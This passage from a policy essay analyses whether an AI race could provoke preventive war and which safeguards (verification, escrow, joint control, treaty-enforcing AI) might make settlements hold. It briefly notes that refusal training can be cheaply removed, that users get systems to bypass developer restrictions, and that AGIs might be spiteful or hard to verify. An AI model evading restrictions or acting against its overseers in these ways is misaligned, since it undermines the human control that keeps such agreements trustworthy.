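That second result applies to people who already had a strong reason to fight, so it does not show that private information is harmless. The stakes in a laboratory are also far lower than in a war, so Quek compared the results with records of Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941 and found that the two kinds of evidence agreed. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to a coming loss of power much as the theory predicts, but they can't show how large a loss would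 make a nuclear-armed government attack.

### The case that AI could shift power this far

AI is progressing quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it was as high as 27 hours for the best public models on newer, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

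At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's can. But fast progress alone does not shift power between them, because the ratio stays at three to one if the rival stays six months behind. The balance changes only if the leader pulls further ahead or gains an ability that lets it win a conflict before the rival gains that ability too.

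Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks superintelligence would probably be such an ability. A country that had it might outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons that others could not resist, or find a way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Delaney estimates that a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries can normally punish a broken treaty by cutting back trade or military cooperation, but they could not punish a country with a decisive advantage. Whether it kept its earlier promises would therefore depend on its goodwill.

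Delaney thinks other countries would not object to a rival's superintelligence in itself. If the rival could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave them alone, they would much prefer that outcome to a nuclear war.

One reader who had studied the subject for some time replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%. How much this disagreement matters depends on how destructive an attack would be. Suppose equal rivals A and B could fight now, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of a prize of 100. B expects 50(1 − d) from attacking. If B waits and A builds superintelligence, A has a probability q of gaining a decisive advantage and taking everything. Otherwise nothing changes and they split the prize evenly, so waiting is worth 50(1 − q) to B. B does better by attacking only if q is greater than d.

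If an attack would destroy 20% of the prize, B should attack on Delaney's estimate and wait on the other estimate. If the attack would start a nuclear war that destroyed 90%, B should wait unless it puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 90%. The decision also depends on how much B expects A to leave it. If B thought that even an all-powerful A would leave it 30, and an attack would destroy 20%, B should attack only if it put the chance of a decisive advantage above 50%.

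Fearon notes that if the side losing power could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to attack early. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* could, if believable, solve the weaker side's own commitment problem in the same way.

The threat has to stay believable as A gets close to its goal. If B expects A's defenses to be too good by then, it has to act sooner. A smaller shift in power is also enough to provoke sabotage if the sabotage destroys little. A war that destroys 20% of the prize becomes certain only if power shifts by more than 25 points, but for an attack that destroys 5%, a shift of little more than 5 points is enough. However, sabotage that only delayed A would gain B less than a victory would, and B might have to repeat it for years.

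### Nuclear weapons and the doubters

Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in a 1995 paper, doubts that AI will cause one this large between nuclear powers. *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in Perry World House's 2025 collection, argues that AGI is very unlikely to end nuclear states' ability to destroy each other's cities.

Before nuclear weapons, a country could do this kind of damage only after defeating the enemy's army, so the larger economy usually had a great advantage. Economic size matters much less now. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids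 by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them after launch. Destroying them would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles. Thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand would have to go right, and the enemy could add decoys. Hacking the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and the enemy could guard against this by disconnecting them from outside networks.

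Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense is even less likely. Missiles can change course at random, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle bombs into enemy cities as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Even a brilliant new weapon design would need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, which would give rivals time to respond. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of generals and leaders, but considers persuasion on that scale fanciful.

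If Fearon is right, the shift that Delaney fears would be much smaller than it looks. Suppose A and B each hold half of a prize worth 100, a nuclear war would destroy 90% of it, and AI raises A's chance of winning such a war from 50% to 95%. A would still expect only 9.5 from fighting, compared with the 50 it already has, so it could not believably threaten war to get more. B would expect 5 from attacking before A's odds improve, so it has no reason to attack first.

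One might object that Fearon's chapter is mostly about invasion, whereas the declining side in his theory fears a worse peace. A country can be impossible to invade and still lose its markets, its allies and much of its influence. Fearon replies that a nuclear state can resist coercion over anything important enough to justify running a nuclear risk. It might still have to accept lesser losses, but it is hard to see why a loss that would not be worth a nuclear risk later would be worth a preventive war now.

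The argument is less reassuring for anyone without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country conquer non-nuclear states or seize disputed territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. Companies and factions inside a government have no nuclear deterrent against a rival that gets too far ahead. If one of two political factions were about to gain control of a superintelligence, the commitment problem between them could be as severe as Delaney describes.

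Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also lean towards the doubters' view. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which the race might lead to a preventive war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, and concluded that a state would be more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

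That second finding fits Powell's condition, even though the state with the monopoly is winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a contest would destroy 20% of it. A has AGI first and would win 80% of the time, but B is about to catch up, which would cut A's chance to 50%. A expects 64 from fighting now. Once B has caught up, it will insist on at least 40, so A can keep no more than 60. A is the declining side, and the 30-point shift against it is large enough to make it attack.

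### When leads leak away

Many leads in technology don't last, because rivals copy what works. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, suggests in the Perry World House collection that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It could let American companies do the expensive research, then obtain the results through espionage and try to use them better. Attacking those companies would then be a mistake, because China would lose the research it hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

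This strategy is possible but undocumented, though espionage looks feasible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI development closely, and considers American projects unlikely to be secure enough to stop it. Stealing information about a project is easier than reproducing the project. For example, a country might steal a training method but have too few chips to use it.

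Leaks reassure the side that is behind only if they come before the leader can use its advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 80% and B will bring it back to 50% within a year by copying A's technology. If A needs two years to turn its advantage into weapons, B can safely wait. If A needs six months, B faces the same danger as if the lead were permanent, because B can't undo a defeat by copying the technology afterwards.

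Leaks can also make the leader more dangerous. A country that expects to lose its lead within a year has a reason to use it while it can, whereas one that expects to keep it for decades can take its time. Burdette and Demelash worry most about the country that expects to lose its lead soon. Better security against theft would therefore give the leader less reason to rush into war, but it would give the side that is behind more reason to fight, because that side would have more cause to fear staying behind.

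A country can also try to make falling behind less disastrous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on resilience and on ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. If such measures worked, a rival's breakthrough would shift power less, so fewer breakthroughs would be worth going to war to prevent.

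### What would settle the argument

Delaney and Fearon disagree mainly about military facts, especially whether advanced AI could find and destroy a well-hidden nuclear force. Governments could learn something by using their best AI systems to hunt for their own submarines and mobile launchers. If these stayed hidden even as the systems improved, that would support Fearon, but a decisive advantage would look more likely if the systems began to find them. Such tests would miss some of the ways an enemy hides its forces, and governments would probably keep the results secret.

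It would also help to know whether a rival can match a breakthrough before the leader builds something decisive from it. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s, and that economies and armies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. The pace of progress METR has measured since then makes the first assumption less safe, but it provides little evidence about the second, which depends on factories, training and institutions as well as software.

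The decision to attack also depends on what an attack would achieve. Mueller's list of possible methods includes missile strikes on data centers, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. These differ enormously in how much they would destroy and how likely they are to start a larger war. A strike that set a project back by two months and risked nuclear retaliation would make no sense on almost any estimate of the danger, but a deniable cyberattack that set it back by two years might tempt even a government that thought the project was fairly unlikely to produce a decisive advantage.

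Leaders will act on what they believe, so even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could lead to an attack. Overlooking a real threat would keep the peace, at least for a time. IAPS notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they continue to doubt it, China has little reason to start a war over an American project, however advanced that project is. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

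This creates an awkward choice for people who advise governments about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reads the RAND research as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Most people would say that policymakers should know what may be coming, which Clark calls a natural response but not an ironclad one. A government that learns how much power a rival might gain may also see a reason to attack first. The warning could therefore make war more likely unless it comes with some way to make the rival's promises believable.

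## What could make a settlement hold

A promise can prevent a fight even if the other side has doubts about it. Suppose A and B agree to split a prize of 100 evenly, and A is about to develop an AI that will make it dominant. B can fight now, which is worth 40 to it, or wait. If A keeps its word, B gets 50. If A breaks it, B gets 8, the value of a 10% chance of winning the 80 that a contest would leave. If B's confidence in the promise is t, waiting is worth

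50t + 8(1 − t)

which is at least 40 when t is about 76% or more.

B needs less confidence if A might never become dominant. If the chance of dominance is 50% and B otherwise keeps its 50, waiting is worth

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × [50t + 8(1 − t)]

and about 52% confidence is enough. If the chance of dominance is below about 24%, B should wait even if it is sure that a dominant A would cheat.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the general rule that B should wait if the probability of betrayal is no more than c/V, where c is what B would lose by fighting now instead of having a lasting peace, and V is what B would lose if betrayed. Here c is 10 and V is 42. B can accept more doubt when fighting is more destructive. If any contest would destroy 90% of the prize, B would need only about 8% confidence that it won't be betrayed, but if a contest would destroy 5%, B would need about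 94%.

An imperfect safeguard can still help keep the peace by giving B more reason to trust A, making dominance less likely, or leaving B better off if A cheats.

### Checking what the other side has

Verification, or checking whether a party is keeping to the agreement, mainly addresses the problem of hidden strength. It can also help with broken promises if it gives enough warning. If inspectors have a 60% chance of catching A while B can still fight on equal terms, betrayal leaves B with about 27 on average instead of 8. B then needs only 56% confidence that A will keep its promise.

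Patell and Guest explain that B would have to check both that A's known AI systems are harmless and that A has no secret ones. The methods for testing whether a system is harmless are still young, and A may not want to reveal how its systems work. A could also change a system after the inspection, since anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

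Inspections are less useful when AI improves quickly. If inspectors need three months to notice cheating and A needs two months to win, B finds out too late. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't predict who will be running A's government in five years.

### Moving in small steps

Parties who don't trust each other can exchange concessions a little at a time. Suppose A and B each have to give up chips worth 40, and a deal is worth 10 more to each than a contest. If they hand over everything at once, a party that cheats keeps 40, far more than the 10 it would gain from the deal. If they exchange the chips in 20 equal stages, a cheater keeps only 2 before the other side stops, and it loses the 10.

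The side that is growing stronger can also make concessions in advance. In an example from Slantchev's lecture notes, *Rationalist Theories of War*, A and B divide a benefit in each of two rounds, and a war in the first round would settle both. B has a 75% chance of winning a war now but will have only a one-in-three chance in the second round. A can offer B the whole first-round benefit, and B doesn't have to trust A to keep a promise about it because B receives it before A grows stronger. This prevents war only if fighting would cost the two sides a combined total of at least a sixth of one round's benefit.

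Building trust in small steps doesn't suit a deal over a model's weights, which change hands all at once. It also takes time, and two governments that planned to do it over ten years might find that one of them had superintelligence after two.

### Sharing the sources of power

A could also limit how far the balance shifts by giving B chips or technology. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80%, and a contest would destroy 20% of the prize. By Powell's rule, B is certain to fight if A's chance rises above 75%. A could keep its chance below that level without giving up its whole lead. If B expects the two sides to split the savings from peace equally later, A has to keep its chance at or below 62.5%.

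This leaves B with the means to defend its share, which a promise to be generous later would not. But B could use the chips to overtake A, and then A, rather than B, would have a reason to attack. Sharing the most advanced models would also be dangerous if they are hard to control, because more parties would have them. A government that believes its lead protects it will be reluctant to sell any of that lead.

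### Joint control

In a jointly owned project, A and B might each hold a key, so neither could use the AI without the other's consent. As the AI got stronger, neither owner would become stronger than the other. This arrangement would deal with the commitment problem more directly than inspections, as long as both keys kept working.

The location of the computers may matter more than the keys. If the computers are on A's territory, A can send soldiers to seize them. By the same rule as before, B should accept this arrangement only if it thinks the chance of seizure is below about 24%. A neutral host would be safer for B, particularly if the host could destroy the machines before A reached them.

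A second, secret project would defeat the arrangement, so joint control still needs verification. The owners would also have to keep agreeing about what the AI should do. A veto protects B from attack, but B could also use it to block a new medicine until A paid for B's consent.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They call this strategy restraint and argue that it would serve America's interests by making a preventive war less likely. They claim only that rivals may fear such dominance, not that AI will make it possible.

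Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when a state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

| Signal | If the state keeps its word | If it breaks its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Pays nothing | Pays later | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Pays now | Pays now | The expense of mobilizing troops |
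| Installment cost | Pays later | Pays later | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Pays now and recovers it | Pays now and loses it | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk and installment costs don't help much. Suppose B will attack unless A pays for a signal that it will keep the even split. If A does intend to keep it, A gets 50 from peace and 40 from a fight, so it will pay at most 10. If A intends to cheat, it can later demand 92, because B will then accept 8, so it would pay up to 52. Any price high enough to deter a dishonest A would therefore already have deterred an honest one.

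The other two signals can work because they make cheating less profitable. A gains 42 by taking 92 instead of 50. If cheating would also make it lose more than 42, even a ruthless A should keep its word, and B doesn't need to know whether A is ruthless. In one case, A's choice whether to send the signal would also reveal its intentions. A ruthless A might be so afraid of losing its lead later that it would rather fight now than become dominant and hold back, and it would then refuse to send the signal.

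Putting that much at stake is hard. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States gained from it. Delaney argued that other countries might be unable to punish a dominant state. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough on its own.

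Escrow creates a more concrete penalty. A third party holds some of A's valuable assets until A has kept its side of the bargain. But if A gets them back on a fixed date, it can attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American users could keep running them remotely while the deal lasted, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

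### Shifting power and shifting intentions

A deposit large enough to deter cheating today may be too small later. If A's AI makes the prize ten times as large, A gains 420 by cheating, and a deposit worth 42 no longer deters it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The deposit could grow along with A's economy, or it could consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical treasures. If A became dominant, it might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the host and B at the same moment.

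Intentions can also change. Elections bring in new leaders, and people who meant to be restrained may feel differently once they have overwhelming power. Suppose B is 90% sure that A's present government is trustworthy, but thinks there is a 15% chance that a trustworthy government will have turned aggressive by the time A is dominant. B's confidence that a dominant A would be trustworthy is then 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, just enough for B to wait. If the chance of turning aggressive is 20%, B's confidence falls to 72%, and it should fight.

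A safeguard may need to last only until the balance of power changes again. If B expects to catch up with A in three years, it needs to trust A only for those three years. Repeated diplomatic contact can help. Diplomatic statements are easy to make, but B can at least notice when A's leaders begin to talk differently.

The strategy has a gap because restraint in Patell and Guest's sense protects only a country's survival. As Fearon pointed out, a declining state may fight because it fears a bad peace. If B were certain to survive but expected a dominant A to leave it with 30, it would still do better to fight now for 40. To remove B's reason to attack, A would also have to make a believable promise about how the prize would be divided.

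### Taking away the option to attack

A could instead try to make an attack impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. An AI might be unable to design a decisive weapon, or it might refuse to, no matter who gave the order. If B were sure of either, it would not have to guess at A's intentions.

Nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably. Users often get today's systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used to build them, and blocking all such research would sacrifice much of AI's value. The AI might also help build a successor without restrictions. A permanent restriction that passed from each system to the next would solve that, but mistakes would then be hard to correct, and someone could use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

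Restrictions could also apply to weapons. "Active shields", an idea from a 1987 book by Eric Drexler, are weapons that work only for defense. Patell and Guest think it would be fairly simple to build a missile that shuts down over a rival's territory, because it only has to detect its own location. But a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. B would also want proof that such weapons made up a large enough part of A's forces.

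Another proposal is automatic punishment. If sensors detected an American first strike, for instance, a switch might cut the power to important military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar rule. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A false alarm would be much more dangerous in a system that disabled a country's defenses.

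Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far from current policy. They also suggest more ordinary steps, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, writing that principle into the documents that describe how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. The wording of such a law would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat lasting more than a week by members of the armed forces, so it might not have covered a quick attack by machines. Announcing new controls on AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are nearly ready.

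Each of these steps is weak, but B may not need much more reassurance. If B is already 70% confident that A will keep its promise and needs to be 76% confident, a few modest measures could be enough. They almost certainly won't be enough if B is convinced that A will become dominant and wants to crush it.

### An AI that serves both sides

A and B could also hand power to an AI whose goal is to carry out their agreement. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a version in which two AGIs build a successor that follows their treaty. The AI's goal could be Critch's rule, which shifts influence toward whoever forecasts better, or something simpler, such as an even division of computing power.

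If it worked, this device would remove the commitment problem, because neither party would have the power to break the deal. It could also make lotteries practical, since the AI could run the draw and enforce the result.

But the parties would have to trust the AI instead of each other. B would need to know that A had not hidden a preference for A in the training data, and both would need to know that the AI would still follow the agreement once it was far more capable than they were. An error that served neither side might be worse than betrayal by a human rival. They would also have to get through the period before the AI was ready, when one of them might still be able to win.

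### When peace costs more than war

Deterrence can cost more than a contest, as Eisenhower feared, and safeguards add further costs. Suppose a contest would destroy 20% of a prize of 100, and A and B would each expect 40 from fighting. If they split the prize evenly and each spend 8 on defenses to maintain the split, each keeps 42. But if inspectors and other safeguards cost each of them another 3, each keeps 39, less than it would expect from fighting.

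Powell adds the danger of waiting while a rival prepares to attack. In his model of arms spending, for very patient sides, at least one will attack if

d < m1 + m2 + (1 − d)(p1 − p2)

where d is the share that fighting would destroy and m1 and m2 are what the two sides spend on defense. p1 is the first side's chance of winning if it arms for war and attacks, and p2 is its chance if the other side does so. With spending of 8 each, suppose that attacking first raises either side's chance of winning to 55%. The right side of the formula is then 24%, more than the 20% that fighting would destroy. Each side expects 44 from attacking and 42 from peace.

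Slantchev lists the cost of peace as a separate cause of war, alongside private information, commitment problems and indivisible prizes. Coe, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that some wars leave both sides better off, in expectation, than peace would have. This follows if deterrence is expensive enough and a war would end the need for it.

For AI, this means the strictest agreement is not always the most stable. A ban that stopped both sides from using AI for science might leave them worse off than a contest would. A nuclear war would destroy so much that even very burdensome safeguards would be worth accepting to avoid it. Sabotage that destroys little is a harder case, because if an agreement takes more from the two sides than the sabotage would destroy, at least one side has a reason to prefer the sabotage.

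### Companies and states

Two companies in the same country can sign a contract that a court can enforce, which rival states cannot do. If A would gain 42 by cheating, a penalty of 50 would make cheating unprofitable, just as a deposit in escrow would. Companies can also merge or form a joint venture, and a government can require all of them to accept inspections, so that none has to accept them before the others do.

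The law has weaknesses too. Courts are slow. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took about five months to reach a ruling, which is a long time if one company is six months ahead. A penalty can't exceed what a company can pay, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Most importantly, a court can bind a company only while the state is stronger than the company. A firm that expected to control a superintelligence might no longer care what a judge would say.

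A settlement between companies in one country may not reassure another country. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Beijing could see an agreement between American companies as preparation for a single national project.

### Could advanced AIs settle more easily?

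Some of these obstacles might be smaller for AIs than for people. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. This could help a party whose strength depends on a secret, such as a better training method. A copy could confirm that B had a 60% chance of winning without revealing why, so B would not have to choose between giving away the method and fighting.

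In theory, parties that can reveal information under agreed conditions and bind themselves to a deal always have some efficient agreement available. But they still have to choose the same agreement, and Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might fight anyway. Early in their development, AGIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or build trustworthy successors. An AGI that could build a more transparent successor might also delay doing so because a rival could pull ahead in the meantime. And some minds may be too complex for even the most advanced inspector to verify.

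Two AGIs that are good at keeping commitments can still make incompatible ones, such as each demanding 60% of the prize. Clifton suggests backup commitments, under which the parties bargain again if their demands clash. A modest improvement in the ability to make commitments could even do harm, since it might encourage AGIs to make more threats.

AGIs could also want conflict more than people do. Training that rewards a system for beating its opponents rather than for doing well might favor spite. A spiteful AGI counts its rival's losses as a gain, so it has less to lose from a fight. Developers could identify and avoid training methods that have this effect. Clifton argues from theory and gives no probabilities, but the argument is a good reason not to assume that greater intelligence will bring peace by itself.

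### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit their programs. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that they also planned a memorandum on military crisis communications, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the dialogue in nearly the same words, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

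Before Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

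The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do little about hidden strength, since each government decides what to report, and nothing about a future shift in power. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The promise about military decisions is useful if both sides keep it, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a person had made a decision or only approved a machine's choice.

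Meanwhile, the United States is trying to keep its lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the improved relationship with China. Such curbs are the opposite of sharing the sources of power. They may slow China's progress, but they also give China more reason to fear what a stronger United States would do.

A worldwide agreement looks further off. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments could still reach a settlement without global rules, but each would need a way to check on the other, and an incident channel doesn't provide one.
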